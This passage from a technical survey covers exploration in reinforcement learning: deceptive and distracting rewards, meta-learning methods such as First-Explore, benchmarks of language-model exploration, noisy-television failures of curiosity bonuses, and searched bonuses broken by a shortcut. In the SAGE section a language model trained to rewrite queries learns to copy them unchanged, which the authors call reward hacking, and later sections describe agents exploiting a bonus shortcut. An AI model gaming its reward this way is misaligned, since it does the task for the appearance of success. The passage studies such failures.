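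Laidlaw and colleagues left this measure out of their comparison partly because it is hard to calculate for an arbitrary environment. The other reason is that it covers every policy the learner might settle on, so it predicts extreme difficulty whenever there are "distracting" rewards, even in tasks that are easy in practice. In their example, one sequence of actions earns a total of T and a completely different one earns T − 1. A single step of lookahead identifies the better sequence, but the measure also covers the case where the agent has already settled on the other.

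The effective horizon also has practical limits. Calculating it exactly requires a complete table of the task, which is why BRIDGE contains shortened games. It assumes a finite set of discrete actions, so it does not apply directly to the simulated robots and their barriers. It also ignores generalisation, which can help an agent by applying what it has learned to similar states, or mislead it, as in the corridor with costs.

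## Tasks in which exploring costs reward

In most of the environments described so far, an agent can practise for thousands of episodes. Suppose instead that it has only ten episodes in a world it has never seen, and its score is the total reward over all ten. It then has to make up in later episodes for any reward it gives up in early ones. The game Invest is a small example, because the player loses reward first and gains more later. In the tasks below, the agent gives up reward in exchange for information.

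### Why an agent can learn not to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents for this situation. The agent practises on many worlds of the same kind, such as randomly generated mazes. In each one it plays a short sequence of n episodes and remembers the earlier ones, typically with a recurrent network or a transformer. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new world only through its memory. The usual objective is the total return over the sequence, where τᵢ is the i-th episode:

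G(τ₁) + G(τ₂) + … + G(τₙ)

In principle, an agent that maximises this total will explore early whenever that pays off later. Norman and Clune (2024), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that standard methods can instead learn not to explore at all. This happens when exploring loses immediate reward and the information is valuable only to an agent that uses it reliably. They describe four steps:

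1. At the start of training, the network is random and makes no consistent use of what it finds.
2. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward.
3. Training makes exploration less likely.
4. Without exploration, the agent gets no practice in using discoveries, so exploring never starts to pay.

Their simplest example is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other nine have unknown mean rewards, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every pull adds noise. On average, the best of these nine has a mean reward of about 1.49, so exploring is worthwhile for a competent agent.

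An incompetent agent faces a different calculation. Ignoring the noise, suppose it tries each unknown arm once, which earns nothing on average and leaves 91 pulls. It then picks the best arm it found in a share q of those pulls and a random arm otherwise. This beats the 50 points from always pulling the first arm only if

91 × [1.49q + 0.05(1 − q)] > 50

or q > 0.35. An untrained agent has a q of about zero and earns about 5 points. Compared with that, the safe arm looks excellent. It is a near distractor for the training process, even though an ordinary bandit algorithm can easily solve each individual bandit.

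### Treasure rooms and ray mazes

Norman and Clune's second domain, Dark Treasure Rooms, is a 9 × 9 grid with eight objects in random places. The agent starts in the middle, has nine steps per episode and observes only its own coordinates. Each object has a reward drawn uniformly between ρ and 2, which the agent receives when it walks onto the object. The objects keep their positions and rewards in every episode of the sequence.

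With ρ = −4, only a third of the objects have positive values, and those are worth 1 on average. A new object costs the agent 1 on average. If it returns n times to an object that turned out to be positive, and never to a negative one, its expected total from that object is

(2 + ρ)/2 + 2n/(2 − ρ) = −1 + n/3

It therefore needs more than three later visits for a net gain in reward. With ρ = 0, every object is worth having and the conflict disappears.

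In the third domain, Ray Maze, the agent sees the walls of a random maze through 15 distance readings. Each maze has three identical-looking goals, each of which independently gives +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The agent can collect only one goal per episode. Trying an unknown goal with n episodes left afterwards adds an average of −0.4 + 0.3n to the total reward. Over four episodes, the best strategy is therefore to try one goal in the first episode and, if it gives −1, another in the second. Its average total reward is 0.64.

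In both domains, the good strategy has an early cost, while an agent that never moves is certain of zero.

### One policy to explore and another to exploit

First-Explore trains two policies that share all but the last layer of a transformer. The explore policy plays an episode, which goes into memory. The exploit policy then plays one episode using that memory, and the process repeats. The exploit episodes do not go into memory.

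Training reinforces an exploit episode if its return equals or beats the best exploit return so far in that world. It reinforces an explore episode if the exploit episode that follows sets a new best. Suppose the best exploit return so far is 1, and an explore episode loses 3 points but reveals an object that lets the exploit policy earn 1.8. Training reinforces the explore episode regardless of its own loss, so the third step of the failure cannot occur. The decoupled Dyna-Q+ agents used two value tables in a similar way, but within a single environment.

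Neither policy alone earns a high total, so after training, Norman and Clune test every possible number of explore episodes k, followed by n − k exploit episodes, and keep the best k.

The table compares First-Explore with three methods that each train a single policy on total reward. RL² gives a standard learning algorithm a memory, VariBAD also infers which world the agent is in, and HyperX adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training. The scores are average total rewards over five training runs.

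| Domain | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure rooms, ρ = −4, ten episodes | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, ρ = 0, six episodes | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze, four episodes | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The two bandit rows show deception especially clearly. Raising the first arm's payoff from 0 to 0.5 cannot reduce the reward available, yet RL²'s total fell by half. Four of its five runs pulled this safe arm every time and scored exactly 50 points. First-Explore's total hardly changed, and it also beat two specialised bandit algorithms, UCB (116.8) and Thompson sampling (123.3).

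In the deceptive treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD learned almost immediately to stand still, and in Ray Maze they turned on the spot. HyperX kept moving in the treasure rooms while its bonus lasted, then slowed down too. This happened whether Norman and Clune trained it for a tenth of the usual time or ten times the usual time. First-Explore explored for two episodes before exploiting. Its total of 2.0 is higher than 1.78, the most an agent could earn by exploring perfectly for one episode and then only exploiting.

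The treasure rooms also provide a scale of deception, since ρ sets how many return visits an agent needs:

| Return visits needed | First-Explore | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| More than 2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| More than 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Part of First-Explore's advantage does not come from deception, because it also outperformed the other methods when ρ was 0. It differs from them in its network and training rule as well as in having two policies. Training a single policy with the same network and rule would isolate the effect of having two. But First-Explore's lead over the best competitor was 16% in the harmless treasure rooms and tenfold in the deceptive ones, so deception probably accounts for most of its advantage.

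Norman and Clune warn that because the explore policy ignores losses, it has almost no incentive to avoid harmful actions. They give the example of a robot chef that endangers people while trying out a recipe. The policy also looks only one exploit episode ahead, so it may miss a plan that spreads an efficient search over several episodes.

### Can reward alone teach exploration?

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, argue that a separate exploration objective is unnecessary if each environment lasts several episodes and the agent can remember earlier ones. They used Q-learning to train the language model Llama 3.2 3B on three-armed bandits and small Frozen Lake grids, with no exploration bonus. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.70 on bandits that lasted 30 episodes on average, compared with 0.61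 for Thompson sampling. When every episode brought a new bandit, it scored 0.04. With its memory cut to 32 tokens, it scored −0.05.

These results do not contradict Norman and Clune's. None of the bandits had a safe arm that the agent could rely on from the start. The training data also came entirely from random actions, so the amount of exploration in the data did not depend on how much the agent valued exploring. This removes the fourth step of the failure. Running the same method on the bandit with the safe arm would show whether random data are enough to prevent the failure.

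Memory alone does not guarantee good exploration either. *METTA* (2026) compares agents over ten episodes in a maze with sparse rewards. Two earlier methods with memory took much the same path in every episode.

Other researchers keep a single policy but change what counts as success. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by the best of M tries, so a bad try doesn't lower the score as long as another is good. Suppose exactly one of two arms gives a reward of 1, and it is the first arm with probability 0.75. With one try, the best policy always picks the first arm. With two tries, it picks the second arm a quarter of the time, which raises the chance of at least one success from 75% to 81%. The paper tested this on small Atari-like games and Craftax, so how well it works against a reward like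 the safe arm's remains an open question.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that search for information over several attempts. During training, its method can set the reward for chosen exploration attempts to zero, so only the later attempts drive learning. This helped on a task that requires many rounds of searching.

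### What a language model finds and what it earns

A language model can act as the exploring agent without further training, using a record of its earlier episodes in its prompt. In this setup, its reward is a poor measure of how well it explores.

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate exploration from exploitation with an ideal planner. After each episode, the planner works out the highest return that anyone could earn using only what the model has found so far. Let R be the model's own return, R_plan the planner's return and R∗ the best possible return in the world. Then

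exploration gap = R∗ − R_plan

exploitation gap = R_plan − R

and the two add up to the regret. In their example, R∗ is 15. An agent earns 9, which is the best it could do with its knowledge, so its regret of 6 is all exploration gap. In the next episode it tries a new path and earns only 3. Its regret doubles to 12, but the planner could now earn 12, so the exploration gap has shrunk to 3.

The test worlds are mazes and grids of rooms, and the grids are adapted from Norman and Clune's. Both contain balls worth 1 to 10 points. An episode ends when the agent has collected three balls or has taken the number of steps needed to reach the furthest room. The models were prompted to explore and gather information about the balls. The table shows results for the grids. Gaps are from the last episode and are given as a share of the best possible return.

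| Model | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Rooms covered | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% | 11.8 |
| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% | 13.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.30 | 67% | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 30% | 5.2 |
| Random walk | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% | 3.1 |

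Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than o1-mini but left far more undiscovered. Only the first three models in the table had clearly smaller exploration gaps than a random walk. All the models did worst in the mazes. Models with higher scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning tended to explore better.

These worlds are mildly deceptive. Every ball gives some reward, but an agent that picks up three low-value balls near the start ends the episode before it can explore further. Grams and colleagues observed that the models spent too much time around the high rewards they had found early, despite instructions to explore. The method requires a planner that can solve the world exactly, which limits it to small worlds like these.

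### Interactive exploration in 2026

The models in that study date from 2024. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, on three tasks with deliberate traps. The score is the best value the model finds within a fixed number of queries, so a poor result uses up a query but takes no reward away, unlike in the treasure rooms.

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve on the interval from 0 to 10. Seven broad hills reach heights of at most 5, and one narrow peak reaches 20.
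- In TreeSearch, it explores a tree of 772 nodes from the root outwards. Three of the six branches at the root are traps, where rewards rise quickly at first and then level off. The other three start low and rise steadily to the best rewards.
- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions they meet. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition on four variables.

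TreeSearch and MaxSatSearch both contain distractor rewards. TreeSearch is more deceptive because its early rewards lead toward the wrong branches. MaxSatSearch is closer to a sparse-reward task, since progress on the other 40 conditions gives no information about the four variables that matter. A random guess sets all four correctly one time in 16.

The table gives average scores with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum. In the column for four threads, the model made four separate attempts with 12 queries each and kept the best result.

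| Model | HillSearch | TreeSearch | TreeSearch, four threads | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Simple search program | 0.97 | 0.96 | – | 0.84 |

The search programs are only a few lines long. For HillSearch, the program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole interval and uses the rest near the best point found. In the failed runs of Qwen2.5-7B that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined, the model often stayed near the first good hill or followed one branch of the tree to its end.

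That habit would explain why four short attempts beat one long one, even though the long one could make all the same queries. If a model picks one of the six branches at random and never leaves it, one attempt lands on a good branch half the time, and at least one of four attempts does so 94% of the time. Periodic summaries that pointed out unexplored areas also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score from 0.33 to as much as 0.62. Researchers would need to run the same tree without the early rewards in the trap branches to measure the effect of the deception.

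Two other studies from 2026 also point to weak exploration. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) concludes that agents miss details of their surroundings mainly because they explore too little, and less because they fail to retrieve stored information. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a budget of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory, so the misleading signal was noise rather than a distractor reward. Three models used most of the budget to re-measure candidates. In one of the simulated settings, another model relied too readily on single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic script did.

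The newest models explore unfamiliar games very well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that give the player no rules, stated goal or intermediate rewards (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The official score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human's, so wasteful exploration lowers it. The best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserves its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

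Some of the earlier failures were therefore due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect from keeping GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing long histories. But ARC-AGI-3 games have no intermediate rewards, and therefore no distractor rewards, so success on them is only indirect evidence about tasks like TreeSearch. The GPT-5 results there are also a weak guide to current models, because JafariRaviz and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

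### A model that learned to copy its input

Deceptive rewards can also affect the training of language models. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach the model Qwen3-4B to rewrite search queries. A search engine ran each rewritten query, and the reward was NDCG@10, which scores the ranking of the top ten results from 0 to 1.

When they reproduced earlier methods, the model tended to settle on copying the query unchanged. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the original queries scored 0.663, while the untrained model's rewrites averaged 0.637. The best trained version reached 0.696, compared with 0.668 for an earlier training method with the same model. This closely resembles the bandit with the safe arm, since copying scores higher than an average rewrite but lower than the best policy.

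Wang and colleagues give two more reasons for the copying. Earlier instructions told the model to keep a query if it could not improve it. Many search engines have also been trained on these benchmarks, so even a sensible change of wording can lower the score sharply. As a result, rewrites that differ only slightly from a good one can score badly.

They call the behaviour both reward hacking and a "deceptive local optimum". The second description fits better if the aim is to find the right documents, because the reward measures how well a rewrite does this, and better rewrites earn more. But the reward is misspecified to the extent that the search engine favours wording it has memorised, because a rewrite that would help with other documents may then score badly.

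Their remedy had two parts. They replaced the cautious instruction with one that encourages new rewrites, and they subtracted a fixed penalty p from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input:

r_final = r_base − p if the query is unchanged, and r_base otherwise.

The paper gives the penalty p as 0.05 in one place and as 0.02 in the ablation, the experiment that tests the parts of the remedy. The difference could determine whether copying scores higher than the untrained model's average rewrite. If the base reward is the plain search score, the reward for copying is 0.613 with a penalty of 0.05, which is below that average, and 0.643 with a penalty of 0.02, which is slightly above it.

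| Training condition on HotpotQA | Search score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious instruction | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Instruction that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new instruction produced the whole improvement. Adding the penalty made the model rewrite almost every query but slightly lowered the score, perhaps because some queries were already as good as they could be and the penalty punishes the model for correctly leaving them unchanged. This experiment does not support Wang and colleagues' claim that an explicit penalty is necessary. However, they did not test the penalty with the cautious instruction, where there was the most copying to prevent.

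## Exploration bonuses that mislead

In most of the tasks so far, the misleading reward came from the environment. An agent with an exploration bonus maximises a different quantity, r + βb, where r is the environment's reward, b is the bonus and β is its weight. The bonus can lead the agent away from the best policy even if r alone would not mislead it. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning a set of distinct skills. That bonus can conflict with the task's reward if a designer adds the two.

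### The noisy television

Suppose the bonus is the error of a model that predicts the next image, and the agent is in a maze with a television. Whenever the agent presses a button, the screen shows 200 pixels, each randomly black or white.

1. At first the model predicts everything badly, so the walls and the television both give a large bonus.
2. The model trains on what the agent sees. The walls always look the same, so the error there falls towards zero.
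3. No model can predict the pixels. The best it can do is guess 0.5 for each one, which leaves an error of √(200 × 0.5²), or about 7.07, however long it trains.
4. The television is soon the only large source of bonus, so the agent learns to keep pressing the button.

With γ = 0.99, pressing forever is worth 7.07β/(1 − 0.99), or 707β. A goal 50 steps away that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode is worth 0.61 at the start. If β is 0.001, the television is worth 0.71, so the combined reward is misspecified and even an agent that learns perfectly will choose the television over the goal. If β is 0.0005, the television is worth 0.35, which makes it a near distractor that can still trap an agent that has not found the goal.

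Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent started in a 3D maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from a goal worth 1. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. They show the slowdown in learning curves but do not quantify it.

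Burda and colleagues added the television to the maze because they had not seen this problem in their experiments on games. They point out that the same persistent error can occur in an environment that is not truly random, if the model is too simple or the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

### Repairs and how researchers test them

RND does not predict the next image, but a random image is almost always unfamiliar, so its bonus can stay high too. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a maze where the agent carries the television and can watch it at any time, and RND gave its highest bonuses for watching. Adding a memory that discounts familiar kinds of surprise reduced the problem. RND with this memory was the only bonus method to beat an agent with no bonus, by 0.9 to 0.85.

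Another fix, which dates from 1991, rewards the model's improvement instead of its error. The bonus is the model's error before it trains on a transition minus its error afterwards, and random images produce no lasting improvement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) presents a version called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). Because a single comparison is unreliable, LPM trains a second network to estimate the previous model's expected error.

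A third approach estimates how much error will always remain and subtracts it. AMA, from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), predicts the amount of noise along with the next image. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), Bhaskara and Wang train a separate network, the critic, to predict the remaining error. They test it on a 30 × 30 grid in which every cell shows a 200-pixel image. The images are fixed in the left half and random in the right half, where the agent starts. The table gives the model's average error on the left half after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

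| How the agent explores | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, based on the image | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Random walk | 2.35 |
| RND, based on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that followed prediction error learned essentially nothing about the left half. Several bonuses were worse than no bonus, though a random walk does well here because the grid has no walls. The bonus for the agent that counted visits did not depend on the images, so the noise can't have attracted it, and its poor result probably has another cause. The grid has no task reward, so these results measure how well each agent learned about its surroundings, not how well it performed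 a task.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its method, which learns how states relate in time, covered a whole grid despite a noisy region. In all these studies, researchers built the noise source themselves or added it to an existing environment:

| Environment | Source of noise | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-room 3D maze | An action changes the channel | Burda and colleagues |
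| MiniGrid rooms | The "done" action randomises about half of the observation | *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* |
| 3D maze with random layouts | The agent can watch a television it carries | *Beyond Surprise* |
| MiniWorld 3D maze | A wall shows random pixels, or the idle action shows a random photograph | Hou and colleagues |
| Atari games | Two added idle actions show random photographs | Hou and colleagues |
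| XLand-MiniGrid, 256 × 256 cells | A region shows random colours | *Temporal Representations for Exploration* |

Sticky actions and slippery ice also make outcomes random, but they don't give the agent a button that produces endless new images.

### What counts as exploring well

An agent watching a noisy television is obviously wasting time, but it is harder to say in general which of two agents has explored better. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines policy π as exploring at least as well as policy ρ if someone with only π's history could produce a convincing imitation of ρ's.

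More exactly, let K(π, t, Q) be the distribution of histories that π produces in t steps if the true world is Q. A decoder G is a procedure, possibly random, that turns one history into another without knowing which world is the true one. The error in imitating n steps of ρ is

δ = min over G of [ max over Q of d( G applied to K(π, t, Q), K(ρ, n, Q) ) ]

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for every n, this error approaches zero as t grows. It explores strictly better if the reverse is not also true.

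The main example is a machine whose alarm may go off once, at a time the agent can't predict, or stay silent forever. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display. Play leaves the display on, showing digits and colours that are partly random but follow a known rule. In both modes, the agent can tell when the alarm rings.

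Inspection is strictly better by this definition. An agent that has inspected knows the rule, so it can imitate the display by tossing coins. An agent that chose play can't reconstruct the answer inspection would have given, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. If a policy inspects with probability s, its error in imitating the inspection is always at least (1 − s)/2.

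Viteri and colleagues then worked out which policies maximise common bonuses. With a pseudo-count bonus, the best policy always skips inspection when the bonus is summed over at least 64 steps. A discounted reward for surprising observations has the same effect, as does empowerment, which rewards the agent for influence over what it will observe. Even agents that maximise these bonuses perfectly skip inspection, so the failures are not learning errors.

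Rewards for changes in belief do better, but some of them favour learning slowly. In a second example, the agent can learn four random bits at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. The total rewards, without discounting, are:

| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier: squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
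| Hellinger: squared changes in the square roots of probabilities | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two pay more for three small steps than for one large one, even though the agent ends up knowing less.

Viteri and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules none of them out in advance, every strict improvement in exploration increases the undiscounted totals of information and Brier rewards. This guarantee can fail with infinitely many worlds. In the alarm example, every policy eventually earns two bits, whether it inspects or not, because the remaining chance of a late alarm shrinks towards zero. Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score that works for any set of worlds, as long as there are finitely many actions and observations. To compute it, they list possible experiments, measure how badly a policy's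 history imitates each one, and subtract a weighted sum of these errors from 1.

The paper proves that no policy can explore completely if the first action reveals one of two bits and nothing afterwards gives any information. It also proves that no algorithm can calculate such a score to arbitrary precision for every computable policy, even with only two simple worlds. The definition ignores the task's reward, so the policy that explores best may not earn the most reward.

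### Searched bonuses and a shortcut

Instead of designing a bonus by hand, a researcher can search for one that helps agents learn. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this on MiniGrid tasks. Each candidate bonus has four "needs", tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. A need h starts each episode at 0.5, may grow over time, and falls when its event occurs. The bonus at each step is the fall in

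V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

The search sets each need's weight w, how far an event reduces it, and how fast it refills, which makes twelve numbers in total.

Metoyer tried 120 candidates chosen by CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on promising regions, and 120 chosen at random. Each candidate was used to train PPO agents on two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, with three seeds per task. The best candidate from each search was then tested on a third task, KeyCorridor, which neither search had used. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, with 20 seeds per result.

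| Bonus | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Best from random search | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Designed by hand | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The CMA-ES bonus transferred best among the general-purpose ones, but only 4 of its 20 agents had solved KeyCorridor by the end of training. All 20 agents with the hand-designed bonus solved it, but on that task the bonus specifically rewarded picking up the key and opening the locked door. The CMA-ES bonus rewards only the first door or box event in each episode. Metoyer suggests that the agent may collect this reward at another door before it reaches the locked one, but did not test this.

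Metoyer then added a shortcut to DoorKey by making MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally does nothing there, set every need to zero and give the agent all of V at once. Agents trained from scratch with the CMA-ES bonus had an average success rate of 0.136, compared with 0.829 without the shortcut. Agents with no bonus did better, at 0.29, although those runs used different seeds.

This is a deceptive reward, not a misspecified one. The bonuses add up to the fall in V over the episode, so they can't total more than 0.64, whereas an agent that pressed once and then reached the goal in 17 further steps would earn about 1.6. Late in training, the agents pressed on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among seven actions at random, and their behaviour remained fairly random.

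A likely explanation is that the shortcut removed the guidance the bonus had provided. Three of the four needs never refill, so after one press the agent gets nothing for picking up the key or opening the door. An agent acting at random has only about a one in five chance of going ten steps without pressing.

Metoyer (2026) reports a similar result in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, from an earlier experiment with a hand-designed bonus. Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the shortcut and 2 of 80 with it. Penalizing each use of the shortcut fixed the problem if the penalty was large enough. In one setting, 3 of 20 agents solved the task with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1. Even without the shortcut, the bonus could mislead agents. When the needs refilled quickly, many agents repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it, although this earned them less than solving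 the task.

### Environments that punish exploration

A bonus can also mislead an agent if unfamiliar places are harmful. Anderson and colleagues noted in 2018 that curiosity makes an agent vulnerable to deception, and suggested a game that punishes exploration, but did not build one. Their follow-up, *Superstition in the Network*, reused the existing games. No one appears to have published a game designed to punish exploration since then.

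Some existing tasks come close to punishing exploration. In *Pitfall!*, A3C did worse with an exploration bonus than without one. In Norman and Clune's treasure rooms, a new object gives negative reward on average, but exploring is still the best strategy over ten episodes. In a game that truly punished exploration, the best policy would leave most of the world unvisited.

Suppose a corridor leads to a goal worth 1 and passes ten side rooms, each with a penalty of 0.1 for entering. An agent receives a bonus of 0.2/√n for its nth visit to a room. The bonus exceeds the penalty for the first three visits, so the agent loses 3 points across the ten rooms and then stops entering them. This loss doesn't affect its final return and would appear only in a score such as regret. If every room had a new random picture in each episode, a bonus based on images would stay at 0.2. The agent would keep visiting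 all ten rooms and lose 1 point per episode, which cancels the reward for reaching the goal.

### How noise changes the ranking

Hou and colleagues compared seven bonuses on MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 regions of the state space that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

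| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Distance between states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Distance in time from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |

LPM ranks fifth without noise and first with it, while prediction error drops from almost level with the leader to last. Some of the decline with noise would affect any agent, because using the extra control wastes a step, but the comparison doesn't include an agent without a bonus to measure how much. The Atari results show a similar reversal. EME had the highest score on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* but lost all of it when idle actions showed random photographs, while LPM lost 3.9%.

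Ordinary games may also favour bonuses because their designers tend to put rewards where players will find something new. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity as their only reward, and one version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. In such games, following the bonus usually leads towards the reward, so a method loses little by giving the bonus too much weight. A benchmark could expose this weakness by running each method on the same level with and without a noisy television, and with and without penalties in unfamiliar rooms. It would also need to run an agent with no bonus on each variant of the level, to separate the harm done by the bonus from the added difficulty.
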